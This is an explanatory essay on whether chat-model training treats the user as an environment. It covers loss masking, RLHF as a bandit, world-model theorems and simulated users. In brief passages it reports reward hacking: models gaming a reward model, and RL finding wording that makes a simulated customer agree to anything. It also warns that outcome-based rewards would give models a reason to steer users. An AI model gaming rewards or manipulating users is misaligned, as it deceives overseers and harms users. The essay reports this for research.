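# Conversation as a training environment for language models: does a chat model learn its user or its evaluation?

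## How chat models are trained, and what would count as an environment

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model (a program that predicts text) that its developers have trained further to answer people in conversation. In much of this further training, the model writes a reply, a person or another program gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The person who asked the question usually plays no part in this process, and nobody responds to the model's reply.

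Once the model is in use, people write back, and how well a reply works depends partly on how they react, such as whether they follow an explanation, supply a missing detail or lose patience. A model could in principle learn to anticipate these reactions. It could also learn only what gets a high score from whatever is used to score it. Researchers disagree about which happens and which they should want.

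The disagreement depends on what "environment" means. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. An environment is whatever responds to a model's actions and so determines what it sees next. In a conversation, that is mainly the other person. An evaluation scores what the model produced but gives it nothing further to respond to.

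### The training stages

A chat model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, by predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Where the text contains an interview or a forum thread, the model has to predict what every speaker says. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* of his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert gives the example of someone who types "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue the questioner's side with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of giving an answer.

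Developers then show the model conversations in which an assistant answers well. They keep the objective of pretraining, with one change that matters here. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, has the form

L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log π(wᵢ ∣ w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where π(wᵢ ∣ …) is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and mᵢ is a switch. In pretraining the switch is 1 for every token. In this second stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers commonly set it to 0 for every token that the user wrote, which practitioners call masking. Meta did so for its Llama 2 models of 2023, in a passage that Durrett, in *Alignment, Instruction Tuning, RLHF*, reproduces for his students. For longer conversations Lambert describes two variants: developers count either the last assistant reply alone or all the assistant's replies. The user's turns drop out of the loss in both.

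*When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which a user asks for a joke and the assistant refuses to engage in humor. The user replies "Good one", and the assistant refuses to recognize sarcasm. Only the two refusals enter the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict "Good one", even though a model of the user would have to predict this reaction to what the assistant did.

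There are decent reasons for masking. The post's author calls omitting it the most common mistake in empirical alignment research, and recalls a friend's customer-service model that, during a demonstration to a potential customer, repeated a sexual comment a user had once typed to it. When a commenter asked why training on both sides should hurt in general, given that related side tasks often help, the author conceded that the worry was mainly about research and that odd effects in ordinary commercial models would be mildly surprising. Another commenter had seen an unmasked model make strong predictions about the human's behavior before the human had written anything. These are anecdotes from a comment thread, but they suggest that masking helps keep users' behavior out of the assistant while losing some knowledge of users.

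Masking the user's messages removes them only as prediction targets. The model still uses them as input when it generates a reply, and masking does not erase what the model learned in pretraining about how people talk. The model gets no further training in predicting what people write to an assistant.

The last of the classic stages is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard historical example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, and used example answers they wrote for supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. For 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine candidate replies to each. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt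 x and a reply y and returns a score r(x, y). Its loss for each pair of replies is −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where y₊ is the reply the labeler preferred, y₋ is the other reply, and σ turns a difference of scores into a probability. Reducing this loss pushes the preferred reply's score above the other's. Then, on 31,000 prompts without human labels, the language model wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores, less a penalty for drifting far from its starting behavior.

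Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers, who were not the users, could misunderstand what a user meant. They asked the labelers to infer the intent as best they could and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. The labelers agreed with one another on which reply was better only about 73% of the time.

Training recipes have grown considerably since then. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, and much of the newer work replaces the model of human preference with a checker, such as a program that tests whether the answer to a math problem is correct. A grader is anything that produces the reward, whether a reward model, a judge model, a test or a person.

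### State, action, transition, reward

Lambert's book illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "on below 70°F". The transition function, P(s′ ∣ s, a), describes how the room warms and cools by giving the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The thermostat can influence the temperature but not the physics, and a policy that works in a small room may do badly in a large one.

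A chat model is a policy that picks a reply (the action) given the conversation so far. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next user turn, given the conversation and that reply. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a user simulator's task in nearly the same way, as modelling P(uₜ ∣ Cₜ₋₁, Ψ), where uₜ is the next utterance, Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation up to then, and Ψ is the speaker's background, such as demographics or domain knowledge. A world model is a learned approximation of a transition function, so a chat model with a world model of its user could predict, well or badly, what the person will write back.

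The chat model cannot read the Ψ in that formula, so its situation is partially observable, meaning that each observation the policy receives reveals only part of the state. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text game in which the agent enters "go south" and gets back the sentence "You are in front of a garden", but does not see the full state of the game world. With a person, the hidden part includes what they want, what they already know and how much patience they have left. The model has to infer these from text.

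The table compares the two kinds of training. It follows the comparisons in Lambert's book and in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), with a conversation as the multi-turn case.

| | Single-turn training | Multi-turn training |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a prompt x from a dataset | a first message from someone with aims the model cannot see |
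| Action | one complete reply y | a reply aₜ at each turn t |
| What follows | the episode ends | the state moves to sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ ∣ sₜ, aₜ), and the model sees the user's next message |
| Reward | r(x, y) | r(sₜ, aₜ), often 0 until the end |
| Objective to maximize | E[r(x, y)] | E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] |

E stands for the average over many episodes, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The average on the right is over whole conversations. The probability of a conversation is a product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the transition function's responses, so this objective depends on P even when P isn't written explicitly. The single-turn objective on the left doesn't depend on P, so it stays the same if users respond to replies differently but the prompts and grader don't change.

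Training on long conversations can still be single-turn training. A developer can take the first five turns of a logged chat as the prompt x, have the model write the sixth, and score it. The user's turns in the log were responses to an earlier system, so the model can't affect them. This training is myopic, meaning it optimizes the model only for the immediate result of its next action. Multi-turn training is also myopic if γ is set to 0 in the right-hand column, because later rewards then have zero weight.

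### A bandit, and its own text

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they trained their model on "a bandit environment which presents a random customer prompt and expects a response"; the environment then returns a reward and ends the episode. The term comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler pulls a lever and receives a payout, but the pull doesn't change the machine. In a contextual bandit, the gambler first sees a clue, here the prompt, about which lever pays best. As a result, Lambert writes, "[n]o state transitions exist" in RLHF.

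Writing a reply is itself a long sequence of actions, one per token, in which early words constrain later ones. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats the prompt and the tokens so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The transition function always appends the chosen token to the text, so all the randomness lies in the model's own choices. The process therefore has states and transitions, but the model has nothing to learn about how they work.

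In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make the same point about the training of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They analyse the set-up of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 trained with an algorithm called GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and gives answer i the credit Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer receives an equal share of that credit. Since the reward arrives only at the end, and the prompt and tokens fix the state completely, Samineni and colleagues argue that a whole answer amounts to a single action. By their derivation, GRPO reduces to a form of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, which a checker has sorted into right and wrong. They tested that simpler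 method on arithmetic word problems and number puzzles, and it performed comparably to GRPO. They also suspect that such training mostly refines abilities the pretrained model already had, but this is a much bigger claim, and their point about structure does not depend on it.

Panchenko's *RLHF without RL*, a 2024 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that in RLHF "the environment consists of the policy itself". The policy, which is the chat model being trained, generates the replies, and a reward model trained on previously recorded human preferences scores them. People add no new judgments while the policy is improving. An ordinary reinforcement learner, by contrast, gets information from something outside itself.

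His supporting evidence is a method called direct preference optimization, or DPO, which reaches the RLHF objective without reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. With the penalty for drifting included, the best policy has a known form:

π*(y ∣ x) = π₀(y ∣ x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y ∣ x)/π₀(y ∣ x)) + β log Z(x). The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two replies' rewards, so the Z(x) term cancels when this expression is substituted into the loss. Developers can then minimize the resulting loss directly on pairs of replies that people have already ranked, without having the model produce any replies during training.

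This argument combines two claims, that no new information arrives and that nothing responds to the model's reply. The first is true of a fixed reward model but less true in general. Ouyang and colleagues note that they could collect further comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the process, and running a program's tests provides information the model did not supply. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning has kept outperforming the simpler substitutes in practice, for reasons nobody has pinned down well. The second claim still holds, because new comparisons and better checkers improve the score without supplying a next turn. *RLHF without RL* reserves reinforcement learning for settings with an actual environment to extract information from, and it names tool use and robotics but does not mention the chat user.

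### A clarifying question, worked through

An example shows what can be lost when there is no next turn. A user writes, "Draft an invitation for 03/04." The date is equally likely to be March 4 or April 3. A draft is worth 1 if it has the right date and 0 if it doesn't.

If the model answers at once, it picks a date and is right half the time. The value is 0.5.

If the model asks which date the user means, the delay and annoyance cost 0.1. With probability q the user clarifies, and the draft is then right. With probability 1 − q the user does not (they write "just do it", say), and the model is back to guessing. Asking is therefore worth

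−0.1 + q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.5q

which exceeds 0.5 only if q is greater than 0.2. With users who clarify nine times in ten, asking is worth 0.85 and the model should ask. With users who clarify one time in ten it is worth 0.45, and the model should guess. The request is identical in both cases, and so are the two drafts. The best policy depends on a fact about the user.

Multi-turn training can pick this fact up. The model asks in some conversations and guesses in others, the rewards at the end average 0.4 + 0.5q and 0.5 respectively, and training shifts the policy toward whichever is higher. It need not form anything one would call an estimate of q; a settled habit of asking would do. (How much a policy must know about its environment in order to act well in it is the subject of several theorems.)

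In single-turn training, the question itself gets a score, c, and the episode ends. The policy learns to ask if c is above 0.5, whatever the value of q, and nothing in the training corrects the mistakes this causes. If raters like finished work and c is 0.3, the model never asks, and it loses 0.35 on every request from users who clarify nine times in ten. If raters find questions considerate and c is 0.8, the model always asks, and it loses 0.05 on every request from users who hardly ever respond.

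A good grader could avoid both. If c equaled 0.4 + 0.5q, single-turn training would give the same policy as multi-turn training. The bandit set-up can therefore still produce sensible questions, but it requires the grader to know how users respond. InstructGPT's labelers had little chance to learn this because they never dealt with the users, and skipping the very unclear inputs removed some of the most relevant cases from the data.

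The example also shows the difference between knowing how users behave on average and knowing which kind of user this is. If half the users clarify nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten, always asking is worth 0.65. A model that could tell the two groups apart and asked only the first would do only slightly better, at 0.675. If the penalty for asking rises to 0.3, always asking falls to 0.45, which is worse than guessing. A model that asks only the first group still gets 0.575, and its whole gain over guessing comes from inferring something about the individual user.

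### An old idea, dropped and partly recovered

Engineers of spoken dialogue systems reasoned this way in the late 1990s, when Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini, then at AT&T, proposed treating a dialogue as a Markov decision process, the formal name for the arrangement of states, actions, transitions and rewards above. The state recorded the information gathered from the caller, the actions included questions and database queries, and the system was penalized for long dialogues and errors. Learning by trial and error takes more conversations than callers would tolerate, so they trained the system with a user simulator, a program that plays the user. Speech recognizers made mistakes, so the field's central problem was deciding whether to ask again or go ahead. In the 2000s Steve Young and colleagues at Cambridge moved to the partially observable version, in which the system kept a probability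 for each thing the caller might want and used those probabilities to choose the next question.

Those systems gave out travel and restaurant information, and they represented a caller with something close to a form with blanks to fill in. Nobody had a comparable form, or a convincing simulator, for a person who might ask for anything. Single-turn scoring needed only prompts, candidate replies and people to rank them, and it produced good results. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. This convenience probably explains most of the switch. Panchenko observed that by 2024 two of the best-known software libraries for RLHF barely mentioned environments.

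Multi-turn training of language models became common again around 2025, mostly for tasks in which the model interacts with machines rather than people. Developers wanted models that could search the web, write code and operate software over many steps, and researchers call this kind of training agentic reinforcement learning. *Agent-R1* (2025) describes the change as a move from a single growing text to a series of recorded turns, each with the environment's feedback. *SAPO* (2026) gives a typical definition of multi-turn training, and its example environment is ALFWorld, a simulated world of tasks that accepts typed commands. ALFWorld receives only the model's command, not its reasoning.

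People fit awkwardly into these definitions. Zhang and colleagues list user messages among the signals that an agent accumulates as it works, but they divide the agent's actions into structured commands, which can change the environment, and text, which they say does not. This is a reasonable simplification for a model that edits files, but in a conversation it leaves out the effect of the model's words on the user. If the question about the date had no effect on the user, q would be 0, asking would be worth 0.4, and no model should ever ask. Other researchers have returned to training against simulated people, now played by language models.

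On one view, scoring replies gives a chat model no environment to learn, so we should not expect this training to teach it how its users respond. Proponents of a second view agree with much of this and want to make the user the environment, by training models on what real or simulated people do over the rest of the conversation. Proponents of a third view argue that developers should not do this, because rewarding a model for its user's later behavior gives it a reason to steer the user.

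## The view that reward training gives a chat model no environment to learn

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award for that work, has made the broadest case that language models never learn how an environment responds to them. He made it in a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*. He was criticizing language models in general, so some of his points concern pretraining, and others fit the reward training that turns a language model into a chat model.

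### Predicting people and predicting what happens

Sutton sees intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. The agent he describes has a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that identifies the agent's situation, and a transition model, or world model. The transition model can cover more than physics, including a traveller's idea of how to get from California to Edmonton.

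Patel suggested that a system could hardly imitate trillions of words of internet text without building a world model. Sutton disagreed, saying that language models only imitate people, who do have models of the world. In his view, the systems can predict what a person would say, but they "don't have the ability to predict what will happen."

Sutton gave two reasons. First, a language model has no goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is whatever brings reward, and without a reward no reply is better than any other. Second, nothing tests the model's predictions. An agent with a world model predicts what will follow from its action, sees what does follow, and corrects itself. Sutton calls this having a ground truth. For the same reason, he rejects the common compromise that imitation gives a model a good prior, which experience can later improve. A prior is a first guess about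 the truth, and he thinks that in imitation there is no truth to guess about.

Patel objected that a language model will predict what a user is likely to say next if asked to. Sutton agreed that the model would answer well. But he denied that its answer was a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model would not be surprised if the user did something else, meaning that it would not change as a result. When Patel pointed out that next-token training consists of such predictions and corrections, Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response.

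Sutton's contrast between predicting what a person would say and predicting what happens next fails for pretraining on dialogue. The model is trained to predict every speaker's words, and in a conversation the first consequence of a remark is usually another remark. When one speaker answers another, the reply is both what a person would say and what happens next. The contrast works much better for outcomes other than speech. Whether a bridge holds depends on the bridge, but a text contains only what somebody wrote about it.

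His answer fits the later stages of training better. Fine-tuning masks the user's turns, and in RLHF no user turn follows the reply, so the algorithm corrects the model for what it says but never for a mistaken expectation about the user.

Pretraining also leaves a gap that more text of the same kind may not close. In recorded dialogue, someone other than the model chose each remark and had reasons for choosing it. Suppose blunt criticism on web forums passes mostly between people who know each other and take it well. A model could correctly learn that friendly answers tend to follow blunt criticism in those threads, and still be wrong about how a stranger will respond when the model is blunt. To find that out, developers would have to record how people respond to the model's own choices. This is close to what Sutton means by experience, which is doing things and seeing what happens.

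The point about surprise does not distinguish between two ways a system can change. When a chat model is in use, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed, so an unexpected reaction from a user has no lasting effect on it. But the model does adjust within the conversation. If a user answers a question with "just do it", those words become part of the input and alter the next reply. Patel gave a similar example of a model that abandons a failing approach halfway through a math problem and starts again.

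Later in the interview, in a discussion of what a person learns in a new job, Sutton said that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, including what particular colleagues like as opposed to what people like on average. He said that in a system that learned continually, such knowledge would go into the weights. Changing the weights seems unnecessary for one conversation, since a model can pick up from a line or two of text that this user dislikes questions. But to learn how often users in general answer questions, it needs the results of many conversations, which the text of the current one can't supply.

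Sutton's complaint about goals does not apply to a model trained with RLHF, because he defines the right thing to do as what brings reward, and RLHF provides a reward. He made a similar concession about mathematics when Patel raised models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, saying that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He added that mathematics is mostly computation, while the consequences of acting in the empirical world have to be learned. A chat model after RLHF therefore has a goal, but its developers reward it based on a judgment of the reply, which does not test any prediction about the user.

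### Rewards given before the consequences

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had criticized that kind of reward a few months earlier in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. In the extracts in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect future agents to operate in long streams of experience instead of short snippets of interaction, to act and observe by more means than human dialogue, and to plan in terms of that experience as well as in human terms. They also expect rewards to come from what happens in the environment, whereas today's rewards come from "human prejudgement".

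Silver and Sutton use "prejudgement" to mean that a person scores an action before anyone knows its consequences. A rater who reads a cake recipe can judge whether it looks good, while someone who bakes and eats the cake can report whether it was good. Silver and Sutton count that report as a reward grounded in experience, even though it comes from a person. They object to the timing of the rater's judgment, and people may still do the judging once the consequences are known.

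A usable test for chat training is whether the feedback prejudges a reply or reports its consequences. A contractor who ranks two explanations of a statistics problem is prejudging them, while a student who says a week later that the explanation got her through the exam is reporting a consequence. A thumbs-up that a user clicks right after reading the reply falls somewhere between the two, since it comes from the person the reply was for, but usually before they have tried to use it.

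Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had made a related complaint in August 2024, when he called the reward model "just a vibe check". He wrote that it gives high scores to the kinds of reply raters tend to like, which is only a stand-in for solving the user's problem, and that developers can't run RLHF for long because the language model soon learns to game it. He thought nobody had yet convincingly used reinforcement learning with real rewards on open-ended language tasks at scale, because it is hard to define winning when the task is to summarize an article or tell a joke. Developers have since trained models extensively on problems with checkable answers, chiefly in mathematics and programming, but this has done little to settle what would count as winning for a summary or a joke.

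Karpathy's and Sutton's complaints call for different fixes. A good enough grader would resolve Karpathy's complaint that the score measures the wrong thing. It would not necessarily resolve Sutton's, because a policy could earn perfect scores from that grader without learning to predict what users do. The knowledge about users could stay in the grader, as in the example of the ambiguous date.

Sutton would not consider grounded rewards enough either. He told Patel that an agent learns its transition model from everything it senses, and that reward is a small though crucial part of this. If a user writes three paragraphs on why an answer failed, reward training of a language model may reduce them to one low number, while an agent of the kind Sutton describes would also learn to predict what the user wrote.

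Silver has since taken the position to its extreme. He told an audience in Heidelberg, Physics World reported, that giving a system the knowledge humans already have does not show how it could learn to solve problems for itself. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, trains by reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia is an investor in the company, so its description is not independent. The approach follows AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo. AlphaZero dropped the records of human games and improved by playing against itself.

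The case for starting without human data is weakest for conversation. AlphaZero could learn Go without it because the rules fit in a short program that computes the exact result of each move. Nobody has such a program for people. Text that people wrote is evidence about a chat model's environment, and discarding it would discard most of what anyone knows about how users respond.

Critics have also asked whether such agents would be safe. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a forum reply from April 2025, grants that they would be more like MuZero, a 2019 program that learned its own model of the games it played, than like language models. The reply strongly disputes Silver and Sutton's suggestion that developers already know roughly how to make such agents do what people want.

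### How much a capable agent must know

Sutton's argument assumes that acting well requires a world model, but an agent might instead rely on a large stock of habits, each suited to its own situation, without predicting anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that one class of agents cannot act well this way. Their theorem is the best formal support for the first view because a companion result identifies agents that need no world model, and those agents look much like chat models trained one reply at a time.

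They start from a simple kind of environment with a finite number of states, where the agent has at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, which makes the environment "stationary" and "communicating" respectively. The agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic, so it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

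The agent also receives a goal. The simplest goals require it to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal can combine simple goals in a sequence or offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ must achieve every goal up to depth n with a probability at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve.

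Theorem 1 concerns the probability P that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n above 1. The observer needs no access to the agent's internals, and it makes no difference how the developers built or trained it.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the state is a user considering a proposal, the action is to make the proposal, and P is the probability that the user accepts. In each bet, the agent chooses a first move, A or B, and then makes the proposal ten times. If it chose A, its goal is to get at most k acceptances, and if it chose B, its goal is to get more than k. The observer raises k from 0 and notes when the agent switches from B to A.

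If P is 0.5, the chance of at most four acceptances in ten is 0.377 and the chance of at most five is 0.623. A good agent therefore picks B when k is 4 and A when k is 5, and the observer divides 5 by 10 and gets 0.5. If P is 0.8, the agent switches to A at k = 8. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same points, because the wrong choice would give it much less than 90% of the best available chance. The agent can't place these bets well unless its policy contains the information about P, even if it has no component that anyone would call a world model.

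The bound guarantees worst-case accuracy, and it tightens slowly. For a user who accepts with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, it is about 0.75 at n = 2, 0.24 at n = 11 and 0.11 at n = 51. The bound at n = 2 is uninformative, because an estimate between 0 and 1 cannot miss 0.5 by more than 0.5. At n = 11, an observer could distinguish this user from one who nearly always accepts. Each attempt at the proposal takes two steps of depth and the opening move takes one, so n = 51 corresponds to 25 attempts.

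Depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible policy, but if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 501, the error bound falls to 0.1. For rare events, though, the bound can exceed the probability itself. When P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.021, about twice P. The theorem therefore allows a quite capable agent to treat an outcome that affects one user in a hundred as if it never happened. Richens and colleagues note that such agents need only a sparse model that covers the common transitions. In a chat system that serves many people, the rare outcome may be a user taking a remark badly.

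Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behavior, then reconstructed the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. The reconstruction worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition.

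These agents planned with an explicit world model, which the reconstruction method had no access to. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an observer can recover a model from an agent that has one. Only the proof supports the more striking claim that agents without a built-in model must acquire one. The proof establishes that the information is present in the policy, but as Richens and colleagues say, this does not imply that the agent uses it to plan.

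### When only the next step counts

The formula divides by zero at n = 1, so Richens and colleagues treated myopic agents separately, meaning agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. They proved in Theorem 2 that even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, an observer who knows its whole policy cannot rule out any value from 0 to 1 for any transition probability.

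The proof starts from the fact that an optimal myopic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to bring about the result it wants. If a user's reaction doesn't depend on which of two replies the model gives, both replies are optimal, whether the user accepts 1% of the time or 99% of the time. The agent's choice between them therefore can't be used to infer P, the probability that the user accepts. Since any set of choices is consistent with such an environment, no set of choices can rule out any value of P.

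The choices still carry some information, because they rank the actions. If an optimal agent picks reply A over reply B when its goal is for the user to accept, acceptance is at least as likely after A as after B. The agent can rank the two replies correctly without knowing how likely acceptance is after either. When the agent has to plan more than one step, the actual probabilities matter, as they did for the question about the date, and a ranking of replies doesn't contain them.

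Single-turn chat training requires even less knowledge of the environment than the setting of Theorem 2. The myopic agent in the theorem has goals about the next state, such as getting the user to accept, whereas RLHF has no next state. If developers replaced the grader with the user's immediate reaction, the transition function would enter the objective, and the policy would have to learn which replies users react well to. By Theorem 2, it still would not have to learn how likely any reaction is.

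### From the theorems to chat models

A chat model trained on single replies may still have a model of its users, because Theorem 2 implies only that this training does not require one. The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from an optimal myopic policy, and a network that carries out such a policy may contain other knowledge, including what it learned about people in pretraining. Reward training could leave that knowledge in place without adding to it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what an agent knows, and that researchers who examine a network's internal activations may find knowledge the method misses. Experiments are needed to determine whether chat models hold such knowledge about users.

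The theorem supports a narrower claim about the source of the knowledge. A chat model may predict its users well, but single-turn reward training didn't require it to. Developers can't infer good predictions from high scores, and they have no reason to expect the predictions to improve as the scores rise. The objection about pretraining doesn't refute this version of the first view, which is the one that matters for choosing a training method.

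Theorem 1 does not show that multi-turn training would fix the problem, because it applies only to agents that perform well across a whole family of goals. The proof needs about n goals for each probability, far fewer than all the goals an agent could have, but they must be the right ones. The theorem guarantees nothing about a model trained over many turns for a single goal, such as the user's satisfaction at the end. In the example of the ambiguous date, if a model has correctly learned to always ask, its behavior shows only that more than one user in five clarifies. Finding the actual proportion from its choices would require giving it the same decision with many different penalties for asking.

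Conversation is also a poor match for the environment the theorem assumes. The model observes only part of a user's state. The environment is not stationary, because users change during a conversation and from one year to the next as they get used to chat models. The requirement that every state be reachable from every other may be the hardest to meet. The agent in the proof has to return to the same state repeatedly and try the same action, but a user who has already heard a proposal is not in the same state as one hearing it for the first time, and the model cannot act at all once the user has closed the window.

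The set-up could still apply if each new user counted as a return to the starting state. P would then be the share of users who accept, and 25 attempts would mean 25 conversations. But the theorem would then cover only knowledge of the average user and would not guarantee knowledge of a particular one. It would also require an agent that is good at goals spanning dozens of conversations with different people, and ordinary chat training, whether single-turn or multi-turn, includes no such goals.

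### Hidden states and random choices

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the policy is deterministic, which matters here because chat models normally choose their words partly at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two sides of every bet would always get at least half of the best available chance of success, while its choices would reveal nothing about its environment.

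The new guarantee is looser. If N is the number of attempts, so that the depth is 2N + 1, and L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ), the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

For the user with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.19 after 25 attempts, compared with 0.11 for the original. After 5 attempts it is 0.59, which is useless. Cifuentes compares this to randomized algorithms in mathematics, which often let people solve a problem with less understanding of its structure than a deterministic method needs.

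A separate result reduces the range of goals that a deterministic agent must be good at. The bets in the original proof have very many alternatives, because each possible order of acceptances and refusals is a different alternative. Cifuentes uses only two alternatives at a time, such as a run of r acceptances or a run of s refusals, and the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

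Cifuentes also removes the assumption that the agent sees the full state. This seems to be what an application to chat needs, but the looser bound holds even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can still meet its goals by acting at random after its opening bet, because random actions in a communicating environment eventually reach every state and the goals set no deadline. It uses its knowledge only in the opening bet, to judge which side is more likely to come true.

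No chat model could work like that, because it would have to send a user random messages until the user happened to be in the right frame of mind, with no penalty for the time this took. Cifuentes points out that the result might become false if delay carried a penalty, as it always does with users. The proof also assumes a finite, stationary, communicating environment, so it still doesn't cover people who change or leave.

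The result also depends on how one defines the goals. Cifuentes defines them by the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying transition probabilities, and Cifuentes leaves open which of them an observer could still recover. A grader that reads only the transcript sets goals about observations. It can reward a tutoring model when the student writes "I understand now", but whether the student understands is part of the hidden state. No one has yet proved that a model trained on that reward must learn what causes understanding.

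## The view that the user should be the environment

A tutoring model can learn what makes an explanation work only if its training includes someone who may fail to understand it. Jessy Lin and Nicholas Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, extend this point to sales, medicine and most other work that involves people. Unlike mathematics or programming, such work requires a model to predict how people will respond, such as what a customer would do after hearing an offer or which explanation would clear up a student's misconception.

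Developers could have models imitate recordings of skilled people instead. Lin and Tomlin think this is becoming too expensive for week-long jobs, and it can't help a model explain a discovery that nobody has explained before. Good tutors and salespeople learn from experience, and Lin and Tomlin want models to do the same by practicing with simulated people played by other language models.

A second copy of the assistant would be the easiest partner to provide, and AlphaZero trained this way, by playing against itself. But self-play works well in Go because the two sides compete. If one copy has a weakness, the other wins by exploiting it, and training removes the weakness. When two copies cooperate, they share the score, and nothing penalizes habits that only another copy could follow. Lin and Tomlin report that agents trained this way on cooperative games learn narrow ways of working with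 other agents and do badly with people.

Language models imitate people much better than those game partners did, but training will still exploit their unrealistic behavior. Lin and Tomlin expect that, with enough scale, reinforcement learning will find any strange wording that makes the simulated customer agree to anything, even though no real customer would react that way. The algorithm maximizes reward under the simulator's transition function, so it favors replies that work better on the simulator than they would on real people.

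### Five faults in prompted simulators

Developers usually simulate a user by giving an assistant model a goal and a few instructions about how to talk, such as "be concise". Lin and Tomlin describe five ways these simulated users differ from a person.

A language model playing a student knows too much. In the paper's example, a model agrees to play a beginner in linear algebra, then understands every explanation immediately, corrects a subtly wrong one, and produces a graduate-level proof. Any explanation succeeds with such a student, so a tutor trained on it never has to learn to explain well or to deal with real confusion.

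The simulated user's memory is also too good. A model can take in a change of 10,000 lines of code at once, while a human reviewer needs it in pieces, in a sensible order. Training with a simulated reviewer that remembers everything doesn't teach a coding assistant to present changes this way. Lin and Tomlin think people's limited attention is already what holds such products back, since a book-length research report is little help to someone who can't make use of it.

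Simulated users are too helpful because their developers trained them as assistants. The simulated patient gives its age and symptoms, then volunteers another symptom, so a model playing the doctor doesn't learn to draw information out. Many real patients hold back information, and others don't know which symptoms matter until the doctor asks in the right way. In the earlier example of the ambiguous date, asking is worth 0.9 with a simulator that always clarifies, so the assistant learns to ask. With real users who clarify one time in ten, asking is worth only 0.45, which is less than a guess.

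Developers could tell the simulated patient to mention a symptom only if asked. Lin and Tomlin doubt that writing such rules by hand would scale, and see little advantage over telling the doctor model to ask more questions.

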